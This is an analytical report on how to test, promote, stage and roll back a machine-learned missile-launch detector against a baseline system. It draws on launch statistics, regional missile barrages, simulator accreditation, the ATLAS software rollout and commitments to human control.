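US Space Command's sensors detected and tracked more than 6,000 missile launches in 2025, about 16 a day (Whiting, 2026, *Fiscal Year 2027 Priorities and Posture of United States Space Command*). The figure covers all the command's sensors, including radars, so it doesn't show how many launches the satellites detected. Gen. James Dickinson, an earlier head of the command, said it had given allies and partners more than 11,000 launch warnings since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 (Everstine, *Spacecom*). Neither figure includes launches the sensors missed, so nobody can calculate sensitivity from them.

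The satellites also record thousands of other hot events a year, such as explosions, fires and plane crashes, according to CSIS's *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*. These are useful too, because in a war the detector would have to pick out missiles among burning fuel depots and exploding bombs.

### What 299 successes show

The reasoning behind the rule of three also works for launches. If an independent list contains *n* launches of one kind and misses are independent, a candidate with a miss rate of *m* has a (1 − *m*)^*n* chance of reporting them all. To show with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is at most 1 percent, the team needs:

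0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

The candidate therefore has to detect 299 launches without a miss. At the 2025 rate, that many would occur in under three weeks. One miss raises the requirement to 473 launches, and two raise it to 628. In the invented example, the candidate missed 5 of 300 known launches, so the upper bound on its miss rate is about 3.5 percent, even if there were no common misses.

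The result applies only to the kinds of launches the team counted. If 290 of the 299 launches were of short-range missiles and nine were from submarines, detecting all nine would show only that the miss rate for submarine launches is at most 28 percent.

Launches in the same salvo are not independent. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of launches by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, where *k* is the number of launches in each salvo and *r* measures how strongly misses within a salvo are correlated, from 0 for independent misses to 1 for all or none. With ten salvos of 30 launches and an *r* of 0.1, the 300 launches count as about 77 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1 percent to about 4 percent. If *r* is 1, they count as ten, and the bound is 26 percent. The team can't estimate *r* from a log without misses, so it should report the bound for several values of *r*.

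### Space launches and missile tests

Space launches are convenient test events because their operators usually publish the time and place. A large rocket also looks much like an intercontinental missile during its first minutes, so a candidate detector that missed a launch in clear view would have a serious fault.

Detecting a space launch is less informative than missing one, because a few types of rocket make many of the flights, from launch pads that the developers know well. Most large space rockets also burn liquid fuel. A solid-fuel missile burns out sooner and has a different plume, and Whiting reports that China has built more than 300 new silos for solid-fuel intercontinental missiles. A candidate could detect 299 space launches in a row and still have trouble detecting a solid-fuel missile.

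Missile tests involve the actual weapons, but each type is rarely tested. A detector that catches ten launches out of ten could still have a miss rate of up to 26 percent. The missiles also tend to fly one at a time from known test ranges.

Weapons tests can reveal flight paths the detector has never encountered. *Fiscal Year 2026 Priorities and Posture of United States Space Command* (Whiting, 2025) reports that in 2021 China launched a glide vehicle that travelled 25,000 miles, partly in orbit, before it re-entered the atmosphere and manoeuvred towards a target in China. Such a weapon could approach the United States from any direction, including ones the early-warning radars don't cover. If recordings of that flight exist, they belong in the test set. A failure to detect it would be important, but a single success couldn't rule out a miss rate as high as 95 percent.

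### Missiles fired in regional wars

Recent wars in the Middle East provide the closest real examples of a mass attack. *Iranian ballistic missile operations* (FDD's Long War Journal, 2026) lists 15 operations between January 2024 and June 2026, totaling about 2,400 missiles.

| Operation | Ballistic missiles |
|---|---|
| 13–14 April 2024 | About 120 |
| 1 October 2024 | About 180–200 |
| 13–24 June 2025 | About 550–570 |
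| 28 February – 8 April 2026 | More than 1,400 |

The two longest operations had the most missiles, but the launches were spread over time. The 2026 war averaged about 35 missiles a day over 40 days, fewer than Iran fired in one night in April 2024.

Before these wars, launches usually came one at a time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning* describes the April 2024 attack, in which a crew of about half a dozen had to check each track while new alarms kept sounding. The magazine's *'Even Better'* reports that warning times and data quality improved in October. By then, the crews had trained on simulations based on the April attack. Officers had shortened the scripts for passing on warnings, which took too long in a barrage, and removed bottlenecks in how many events the data systems could record. The military had also updated the software. With so many changes, nobody can tell how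 much of the improvement came from the software.

The bottlenecks matter for a shadow run because they were outside the detector. A candidate that found all 200 missiles would not have helped much if the next system could record only some of them.

Officials have also praised the satellites' performance in the 2026 war. Whiting said in April that they could detect Iranian launches and inform troops in real time (Combs, 2026, *No one can hear you screen*). These accounts come from the people who run the system, and none includes a miss rate or a typical delay.

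Even the number of missiles can be uncertain. For the October 2024 attack, the Pentagon counted about 200 and Israel more than 180. Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time* suggests that about 20 failed soon after launch, when satellites could detect them but Israeli radars could not. Videos of 45 or 46 of the launches show four failures, which fits this explanation, though both official totals are approximate. If a shadow team scored candidates against the Israeli count, one that missed the 20 failed missiles would appear perfect, while one that correctly reported all 200 would appear to have raised 20 false alarms.

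The 2026 war also damaged warning sensors. Iranian attacks reportedly hit several US radar sites (Defense One, *Iran war reveals protection of space assets on bases has to ‘evolve’*, 2026). The Aviationist (2026) described photographs of damage to a US-made early-warning radar in Qatar. Space Force general Christopher Fernengel said an enemy had "targeted and destroyed" US space capabilities for the first time (Breaking Defense, 2026). A shadow run during those weeks could have tested the candidate on real gaps in the radar data, but not on the loss of a satellite, because Iran posed little threat to satellites.

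These wars provide thousands of events for testing launch detection, but each barrage is closer to a single event for testing attack characterization. Even if the detector answered correctly in all 15 operations, its true error rate could be as high as 18 percent. With only the four largest operations, it could be as high as 53 percent. The team could count each salvo in the longer operations separately, but salvos from the same war are not independent. The wars also differ from a surprise attack with intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles, because almost all the missiles were short- or medium-range and the crews in April 2024 were expecting an attack.

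### Playing back recorded launches

The team can play back the October 2024 attack to both detectors and compare their delays, counts and predicted impact areas. It can repeat the playback with one satellite's data missing or with the computers already under load.

The playback should include the hours before and after the barrage, because a recording that starts with the first missile doesn't test whether the candidate detects the change from quiet to attack.

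Recordings from retired satellites are harder to use. The first-generation satellites detected Iraqi missile launches in the 1991 Gulf War, according to Albon. But if engineers convert their images to resemble those from newer satellites, the conversion might cause the detector to miss a launch.

### From single launches to a mass attack

A detector's performance on single launches does not determine whether it will recognise an attack. If it independently missed 1 percent of missiles, it would have an 87 percent chance of missing at least one in an attack of 200. This would hardly matter for recognising the attack, because it would still report about 198. A failure that affected most of the missiles together would be more dangerous.

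Software that combines data from several satellites can fail when missiles launch simultaneously. If two satellites each see ten plumes from the same missile field, there are 10!, or about 3.6 million, ways to pair them. The geometry rules out most pairings, but launches close together may leave several plausible ones. A wrong pairing can make the software misplace a missile or report one that doesn't exist.

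*Saturation* can mean that a sensor receives more light than it can measure or that a computer receives more data than it can process in time. Both problems would be more likely in an attack, especially one that included nuclear explosions in space. The attacker could also damage sensors or jam the links that carry their data. GAO notes that the high-orbit warning satellites are few and stay in predictable positions, so losing one would matter.

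Simulation can represent some of these conditions much better than others.

| Condition | What simulation can represent well | What its designers have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous launches | Number, timing and overlap of plumes | The attacker's plan |
| Saturation | Computer load, and sensor limits that engineers have measured | Sensor behaviour near a nuclear explosion |
| Decoys | Known designs | Secret designs, and heat sources that imitate a plume |
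| Jamming | Missing, late or corrupted messages | New methods, and false data that look plausible |
| Damaged sensors | A complete loss of data | Faulty readings from a partly working sensor |
| Unfamiliar trajectories | Any path that physics allows | The heat signature of a vehicle nobody has observed |

Decoys matter more for radars and for satellites that track objects in space, because missiles usually release them after the boosters burn out. A test of launch detection can therefore include fewer decoys than a test of attack characterization.

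### Injecting simulated missiles

In an injection test, engineers start with the path of an imaginary missile and calculate the brightness of its plume at each moment. They can use measurements of real missiles, such as the catalogue of infrared signatures kept, according to CSIS, by the National Air and Space Intelligence Center. They then reduce the brightness to allow for the atmosphere, blur the plume as the telescope would, and add it to the right pixels in the copied images. They should add it before preprocessing so that it goes through the same steps as a real plume.

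Injection is more realistic than a fully simulated scene because the background is real, with that day's clouds, sunlight and sensor noise. An injected attack of 300 missiles can also test the whole chain, showing whether the candidate runs out of memory, whether its messages arrive in order and whether a copy of the receiving software can display them. No other substitute for a real attack lets the team repeat one of that size with one thing changed each time.

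The team should run two copies of the candidate, one on the normal live feed and one on a feed with injected missiles, because the extra load could change how a single copy handles real events. A copy of the baseline should also receive the injected data, since the certified system itself must not. The team should list the simulated missiles in a separate file, because the candidate might respond to any marks in the data.

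Injected data might reach the live warning system, as simulated data did at NORAD in 1979. Injecting on the candidate's side of the one-way link greatly reduces that risk, but a simulated attack is still more dangerous inside the warning centre than in a laboratory, because someone could copy a screen or connect the wrong cable. The largest injected attacks can therefore run on recorded backgrounds in a separate building, where the test loses little except the current day's conditions.

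False confidence is harder to prevent. The team could inject 30,000 simulated missiles in a week, and if the candidate detected them all, the upper bound on its miss rate for simulated missiles would be 0.01 percent. Its miss rate for real missiles could differ by an unknown amount because the simulator doesn't match reality exactly, and more injections wouldn't reduce that difference. If the simulator made plumes slightly too bright, the candidate might miss 5 percent of real missiles.

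### How officials accredit a simulator

A simulator normally goes through three steps before the Pentagon relies on it in an operational test. *Verification* checks that its code does what the designers intended. *Validation* compares its results with the real world. *Accreditation* is an official's decision that the simulator is good enough for a particular use. The simulations in the 2016 SBIRS test were accredited.

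Validating a launch simulator depends on real data. The Department of Defense's *2014 Report to Congress on the Ballistic Missile Defense System (BMDS)* states that accreditation is possible only with enough good flight-test data. Engineers can simulate a real launch with the same missile type, weather and satellite position, then compare the simulated brightness with the recorded brightness. They should include some launches that they didn't use to adjust the simulator.

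Thousands of single launches are available for such comparisons, so engineers can have a good deal of confidence in a simulator of single plumes. For mass attacks, they have only the regional barrages. Accreditation for single launches should not automatically cover an attack of 300 missiles, because single-launch comparisons would not reveal errors in how the simulator handles overlapping plumes or overloaded sensors.

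Missile defense has had trouble with this problem for years. Dent (2016), in a briefing on how testers validate their simulations, calls missile defense "a complex federation of systems". In its report for fiscal year 2025, DOT&E still listed realistic threats and an adequate set of accredited simulations, with documented limits, among the top five challenges. Sherman (2025) writes in *DOT&E warns of key missile defense assessment gap as MDA pulls funding* that an earlier DOT&E report found the Missile Defense Agency had struggled to keep pace with new missiles, electronic warfare and countermeasures.

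Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon's testers wanted accreditation to cover countermeasures, realistic numbers of missiles, electronic attack and debris. They also wanted relevant flight tests to come before the main simulation runs, to help validate the models. A launch detector is easier to simulate than a battle between missiles and interceptors, but countermeasures, realistic numbers of missiles and electronic attack would also matter in testing one, though debris would not.

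### When the candidate trained on the same simulator

Even an accredited simulator can give misleading test results if developers also used it to train the candidate. Suppose the simulator makes every plume brighten smoothly, whereas real plumes flicker. The candidate may learn to treat smooth brightening as the sign of a missile. It will then detect nearly all the injected missiles but may do much worse on real ones.

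The simulator might still be good enough to test a detector that had never trained on its output. The official who accredits the simulator therefore needs to know how the developers trained the candidate. If the baseline's developers used an older version of the simulator, the baseline may have the same problem, and comparing the two detectors could also mislead.

A second, independently built simulator can expose this kind of error. Suppose the candidate detects 99.9 percent of missiles from the first simulator and 93 percent of equivalent missiles from the second. The gap shows that the candidate depends on details that the two simulators represent differently. Engineers can then compare those details with real recordings to see whether either simulator is wrong.

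Similar scores from the two simulators would be reassuring only if the simulators were independent. Two teams that write separate code may still use the same signature catalogue and intelligence about enemy plans. They may also make the same mistakes in the hard parts, as the separately written missile-defense programs did. The second team should use different measurements where it can, and list the sources that both simulators share.

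Engineers can also train a separate program to tell injected plumes from real ones. If it succeeds on new examples of the same missile types under the same conditions, the simulation contains some flaw that the candidate might also have learned. If it fails, the flaws may be small or the program may be poor at finding them.

### Withholding events and searching for failures

A group outside the development team can keep some real launches and simulated attacks secret until the final test. Withholding a whole category is more informative than withholding launches at random, which mainly tests whether the candidate can handle launches like those in its training data. For example, developers could train one version without any barrages of more than 20 missiles, and the outside group could then test it on the attacks of April and October 2024.

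Success on the held-out barrages would be direct evidence that this training method can extend from small groups of launches to large barrages. It would not prove that the method can extend from regional barrages to a nuclear attack, which is a larger step. The test also requires the developers to leave out some of their best training data. They could put the barrages back into the training set afterwards, but that would create a new version, and the earlier result would support the method more than the new version.

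Random tests are poor at finding rare weaknesses. If the candidate fails in one simulated attack out of 100,000, then 10,000 random attacks have only about a 10 percent chance of including a failure. A deliberate search is more efficient, and an attacker would also search this way. A program can vary the cloud, the sun's angle, and the missiles' timing, spacing and brightness, keeping the changes that lower the candidate's scores. Human testers can add tactics the program was not designed to consider.

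The nuclear-test monitors planned something similar for NET-VISA. Le Bras and colleagues listed two artificial cases for stress tests: an explosion near an earthquake during its many aftershocks, and an explosion where the sensor network is weakest. Someone trying to hide a nuclear test might choose either. For a missile detector, equivalent cases might be a launch beside a large wildfire or one timed for when stray sunlight is worst.

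The team can't use the results of such a search to estimate a miss rate, because the search favours hard cases. The team also needs to check each failure, since it may come from an error in the simulator or a plume that no real missile could make. If a search finds no failures, the team should report how many cases the search tried and which conditions it could vary. For example, a search that never varied the number of missiles could not have found an overload fault.

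### What exercises add

Military exercises test what people do after a warning. Whiting's 2026 statement describes several, including Elite Constellation, in which multiple commands practise their war plans at the same time, and Nimble Titan, which explores missile-defense policy with allies. Such exercises can reveal confusing messages or disagreements about who should act. But if the organisers announce that 200 missiles are on the way, no detector has to find them, and the exercise provides no evidence about the candidate.

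The organisers can include the candidate by starting with injected sensor data, so that the same attack tests the detector, the software that receives its messages and the off-duty crews who read them. Some sessions should contain no attack, only busy weeks of ordinary launches and the candidate's real false alarms. Otherwise, crews will learn to expect an attack in every session, and the exercise won't show whether they can recognise a false warning.

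## Deciding whether to promote the candidate

When the run and the added tests are over, officials have four choices.

| Choice | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Promote the candidate | It has met every claim in the plan and done at least as well as the baseline on simulated attacks |
| Extend the run | A claim is still "not shown", and more ordinary months could settle it |
| Retrain the candidate | It has failed a claim for a reason that engineers understand and can probably fix |
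| Reject the candidate | It has failed, and the likely improvement isn't worth another run |

Extending the shadow run makes sense if it missed an equinox or included too few submarine launches. An extension isn't a valid response to a failed claim, because the team would be collecting data until the result looked good. It also can't settle doubts about how the candidate would perform in a mass attack, since the extra months would contain no attack.

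In the invented 180-day example, the candidate detected more launches than the baseline but missed five that the baseline caught, and it raised twice as many false alarms. Unless the team can explain those five misses, officials have to choose between retraining the candidate and rejecting it.

### Comparing the gain with the loss

Promotion is worthwhile on average if its expected gain is larger than its expected loss:

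*a* × Δ*s* × *M* > Δ*f* × *F*.

Here *a* is the chance of an attack in a given year, Δ*s* is the attack sensitivity that the candidate adds, and *M* is the harm from missing an attack. Δ*f* is the number of extra false indications of attack per year, and *F* is the harm from each one.

| Term | What the shadow run contributes |
|---|---|
| Chance of an attack | Nothing |
| Added attack sensitivity | It can expose some faults, but the estimate rests on simulated attacks and judgement |
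| Cost of a missed attack | Nothing |
| Extra false indications of attack | A loose upper bound, about six a year after 180 quiet days |
| Cost of a false indication | Nothing |

The shadow run measures routine false alarms well. Officials can include the harm from these alarms on the right-hand side, but it is mostly lost time and reduced trust among crews.

*M* should include only the extra harm caused by this detector failing to detect an attack, because an attack would do terrible damage even with perfect warning, and radars might still detect the missiles. *F* has to include the small chance that a false warning starts a war.

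Some more invented figures show how the comparison works. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 a year and the candidate adds five percentage points of attack sensitivity. Suppose also that a missed warning makes a nuclear war 10 percent worse, and that a false indication of attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting one. If *W* is the harm done by a nuclear war, the added sensitivity reduces the expected harm by 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.1*W*, or 0.000005*W*, a year. Each extra false indication increases it by 0.00001*W*. Promotion is worthwhile if the candidate causes fewer than one extra false indication every two years. By the rule of three, it would take six years without an extra false indication to show that the rate is that low.

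If the candidate were instead one point less sensitive to attacks than the baseline, promotion would be a mistake even if it added no false indications. The decision therefore depends on whether Δ*s* is positive, which the log can't show.

Even if nobody knows these numbers, officials who promote or reject a candidate are acting on some view of them, and writing the numbers down lets other people challenge that view. The team should try a range of values and report which ones would change the decision. It should also consider when the false indications would come. Commanders in a crisis already half expect an attack, so the yearly average understates the danger of a detector that gives false indications mainly when many missiles are flying.

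### What survives retraining

If engineers retrain the candidate to stop it from reporting a certain kind of sunlit cloud, it might also miss a dim missile that it used to catch. The count of its successes therefore restarts at zero after each retraining.

Some of the team's work still applies to the new version. The analysts' verdicts hold because whether a launch was real does not depend on which version processes the data. Engineers can run the saved images through the new version and find out within days which outputs have changed, as long as it was not trained on those images. Tests of the data link and the message format also remain valid if those parts are the same.

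Deciding how much the old version's successes should count is harder. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, list model retraining among the changes that put past evidence in doubt. They criticise the common practice of reusing either all the old evidence or none of it. In their example, an assessor is 90 percent sure that a self-driving car's new conditions are no worse than its old ones. A thousand old driving scenarios without a failure then count as much as about 120 new ones. With 200 new scenarios, adding the thousand old ones raised the assessor's confidence from 84 to 90 percent, and more old ones would have added little. The example is about a move from winter to summer driving with the same software, so a missile-warning team shouldn't use its ratio of old to new scenarios.

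Regulators already use "no worse than before" as a standard. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval process for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and French railway law requires changes to be "globally at least equivalent" in safety. Littlewood and colleagues calculated what an assessor can conclude from such a belief. Suppose an assessor is 99 percent sure that the old system fails at most once in every 1,000 times it has to act, and 90 percent sure that the new one is no worse. In the least favourable case, the new system's expected chance of failure is 11 percent before any tests. It falls to 0.5 percent after ten successes and about 0.1 percent after a thousand, but further successes can't bring it below 0.1 percent. The old system's record therefore helps the assessor show quickly that the new system meets the same standard,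 but not that it is better.

When a failure prompts the retraining, keeping the detector's earlier record can be more cautious than restarting the count from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright, who found it more conservative to count both the failure and the earlier successes and to assume that the repair changed nothing.

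Under the bounds used earlier for false attacks, the timing of a false indication determines whether counting it or starting over requires the longer wait. Showing a rate of at most one a year takes three years without a false indication. If one occurs after six months, counting it raises the total to 4.7 years, so the team needs 4.2 more years, compared with three after a fresh start. If it occurs after two and a half years, counting it leaves only 2.2 years to go, while a fresh start would still take three. The team should use whichever method requires the longer wait.

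### Replacing the baseline or keeping both

Officials can also keep both detectors. The system could report a launch when either detector does, or only when both do.

| Arrangement | Known launches reported, out of 300 | False alarms in 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline alone | 288 | 17 |
| Candidate alone | 295 | 35 |
| Either detector | 300 | 45 |
| Both detectors | 283 | 7 |

The "either" rule catches all 300 known launches because the example's list of launches came from the detectors' own reports. It would miss any launch that both detectors missed.

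The best arrangement depends on how many false alarms are as bad as one missed launch. If the number is below 2, requiring both detectors is best. Between 2 and about 2.3, the baseline alone is best, and above that the "either" rule is best. The candidate alone is never best. In this example, the case for adding the candidate is stronger than the case for replacing the baseline with it.

The difference between the two rules matters more for attacks. The "either" rule is at least as sensitive as the better detector, and the "both" rule is at most as sensitive as the worse one. If the detectors' sensitivities are 90 and 80 percent, "either" would report between 90 and 100 percent of attacks and "both" between 70 and 80 percent. Assuming that the detectors miss attacks independently would give exact figures of 98 and 72 percent, but Littlewood, Popov and Strigini call that assumption unrealistic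 in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*. Under the "both" rule, a candidate that ran out of memory during a mass attack would block the baseline's correct warning.

The "either" rule leaves the warning crew to settle disagreements between the detectors. In the example, the crew would face 55 in 180 days, or about one every three days. Of these, 17 were real launches, so the crew couldn't safely dismiss a report just because only one detector made it. During the shadow run, analysts could wait for radar tracks and launch announcements. A crew facing a possible submarine-launched missile has only a few minutes for the whole warning process, so it could spend perhaps one or two minutes on the disagreement.

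The crew therefore needs a rule for reports it can't settle in time. The safest rule is probably to pass the report on, marked as coming from one detector, and let commanders compare it with radar. If both detectors report, the crew should still count them as one source.

### Managed upgrades

In a *managed upgrade*, a new software release runs beside the old one, and researchers have studied how to decide when to switch. *On Dependability of Composite Web Services with Components Upgraded Online*, by Kharchenko, Popov and Romanovsky, is about online services that depend on other companies' software, as a travel site might depend on an airline's booking system. The airline could replace its software at any time, and the new release might be worse.

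Their solution is to send each request to both releases. The travel site keeps using the old release's answers while a monitoring program compares the two and uses Bayesian inference to update the owners' confidence in the new one. Gorbenko, Kharchenko and colleagues (2004) have the site switch once the owners are confident enough that doing so will not make the whole service less dependable. If the old release is no longer available for comparison, Kharchenko and colleagues suggest lowering the stated confidence each time a new release appears.

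To apply this to the invented example, suppose the team starts with no view about how the disagreements will split. The candidate alone detected 12 launches and the baseline alone detected 5, which gives a 95 percent probability that the candidate is more sensitive to ordinary launches. This seems stronger than the earlier p-value of 0.14, partly because the p-value counts uneven splits in either direction. The candidate alone raised 28 false alarms and the baseline alone raised 10, which leaves only a 0.2 percent probability that the candidate raises fewer. Under a rule that required 95 percent on both measures, the team would keep the baseline.

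For missile warning, the team should use the analysts' verdicts as the answer key. Kharchenko and colleagues suggest that the old release can serve this purpose, but that would count its mistakes as correct. The team also needs a separate requirement for attacks, because confidence based on ordinary launches doesn't cover them.

### Giving authority in stages

Promotion doesn't have to happen all at once. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes upgrade software for robots and similar AI systems that moves each new version through a series of states, including "shadowed", "active", "demoted" and "rolled-back". A missile-warning team could use similar stages:

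1. The crew sees the candidate's reports but can't pass one on without other evidence.
2. The candidate can add reports to the warning channel but can't cancel the baseline's.
3. The candidate becomes the main detector, and the baseline runs in shadow mode.
4. The military retires the baseline.

The candidate should be allowed to add reports before it is allowed to cancel them. Added reports may cause false alarms, which the shadow run measured fairly well. The run produced no direct evidence about missed attacks, which may result from cancelling reports.

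Salako and Muhammad describe a statistical method by Bishop and colleagues, called confidence bootstrapping, for deploying self-driving cars in stages. It begins with a small deployment to limit the risk, and each period without an accident supports a stronger prediction for the next. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) similarly argues that a company might reasonably deploy cars while their safety is still uncertain, if it can rely on feedback from the road to reduce the uncertainty quickly.

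A missile detector would get such feedback on false alarms and ordinary launches but not on attacks. Officials should therefore require new attack simulations before the third stage, rather than let the candidate advance just because time has passed.

### Going back to the old system

*Rollback* means returning authority to the old version after a problem. *TensorFlow-Serving* (2017) describes a simple version of this in Google's software for running machine-learning models. Operators try a new model on a copy of some of the traffic before unloading the old one, and they can switch back if a flaw appears later.

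The crew might discover a flaw in the promoted model during an attack, when reloading the baseline could take too long. Engineers should therefore keep the baseline loaded and receiving live data, and keep its connection to the warning displays working but switched off. The crew should practise and time the return to the baseline. The officer in charge of the shift should be able to order it without asking permission.

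Officials should write down in advance which events require a rollback. An unexplained false indication of attack or a missed bright launch would be good reasons. A single routine false alarm would not be, since such alarms already occurred during the shadow run.

Keeping the baseline in shadow mode after the switch, called *reverse shadowing*, also continues the comparison. In the invented example, the baseline alone caught five launches in 180 days, so it would reveal about ten of the candidate's misses a year. Some might involve missile types that nobody launched during the original run. The earlier problem with pointed sensors is reversed, because operators will now point them at launches the candidate reports, giving the baseline better images of those launches.

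Reverse shadowing needs an end date, or at least a review date. The parallel operation at Cheyenne Mountain had no fixed end date and was expensive. The old detector also becomes less useful as missiles change and the Space Force replaces its satellites, because a detector built for one set of satellites may not work well with the next. A full year of reverse shadowing would at least cover every season.

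### ATLAS: accepted before its predecessor could retire

The military recently accepted ATLAS, the Space Force's software for tracking satellites and debris, but kept its predecessor, SPADOC, which dates from the 1980s. An earlier replacement programme had spent nearly $1 billion when the military cancelled it in 2018, according to Breaking Defense's *Space Force declares ATLAS space domain awareness software ‘operational’* (2025).

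DOT&E's *Space Command and Control System (Space C2)* reports that four test events in fiscal year 2023 yielded little relevant operational data because the software was late and unstable and there were too few trained operators. Engineers kept the software stable throughout a later test, but the Space Force reduced the test's scope because no capability was fully developed. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026) found that ATLAS "as tested" lacked the minimum capability needed to retire SPADOC.

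The system went through upgrades and a trial period between that test and its acceptance in September 2025, so the finding doesn't describe exactly what the Space Force accepted. But DOT&E also reported that the Space Force was still not ready to retire SPADOC.

The trial compared ATLAS with the older system, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Long-Delayed Space C2 System Ready for Operations*. Operators were already using ATLAS as their primary system and publishing its data, so the trial was not a shadow run. DOT&E says the trial began in August 2025, but Breaking Defense describes it as nearly a year long, so they may be counting different stages.

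In March 2026, an official said there was a "deliberate plan" to retire SPADOC that year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Key Space Force C2 Upgrade Still Faces Issues*. About six months after ATLAS was accepted, Ayre's *ATLAS* reported that the system had processed more than 120 launches and that its commanders said it was working as intended. The Space Force later raised the figure to more than 170. These counts show heavy use but don't measure how many errors ATLAS made. *Atlas System Evolution* (2026), a page by the main contractor, L3Harris, says ATLAS "replaced" SPADOC, but neither it nor the official accounts announce a shutdown.

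Accepting ATLAS while keeping SPADOC was defensible, since operators gained the new system's benefits and could use the old one for functions ATLAS still lacked. The choice was less risky than it would be in missile warning, because operators can often correct a tracking error with later observations. A missile-warning team can still decide separately whether to accept the candidate and whether to retire the baseline. Before retiring the baseline, the team should list every baseline function that other systems and crews rely on, and test the candidate on each one.

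ATLAS also keeps changing. L3Harris says half of its work on the system goes into enhancements, including refined algorithms. The company plans to deliver a separate environment for testing and training in 2027, more than a year after acceptance. If a missile detector changed this often, much of the evidence for its promotion would soon be out of date.

### Who may grant authority

The team that runs the shadow test can recommend promotion but can't order it. The head of Space Operations Command, now Combat Forces Command, accepted ATLAS. DOT&E approved the test plan, observed the Space Force's test and reported on it. Attack warning involves further approvals, including US Strategic Command's certification and nuclear certification.

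US law does not set a specific test for a learned missile detector. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. The provision deals mainly with what happens after a decision, so it would not stop the military from promoting a learned detector that informs one. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon went further and promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing such decisions as well as executing them. A later administration can change that executive policy without Congress.

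President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement from the talks included this. According to China's account, which Thorbecke quotes, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither side's wording defines involvement or control, or provides a way to check compliance.

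A learned detector could satisfy all these commitments as long as people assessed its reports. That assessment guards against false alarms if the crew has radar data and a few minutes to compare the reports with it. It does much less to prevent a missed attack, because the crew then has no report to assess.
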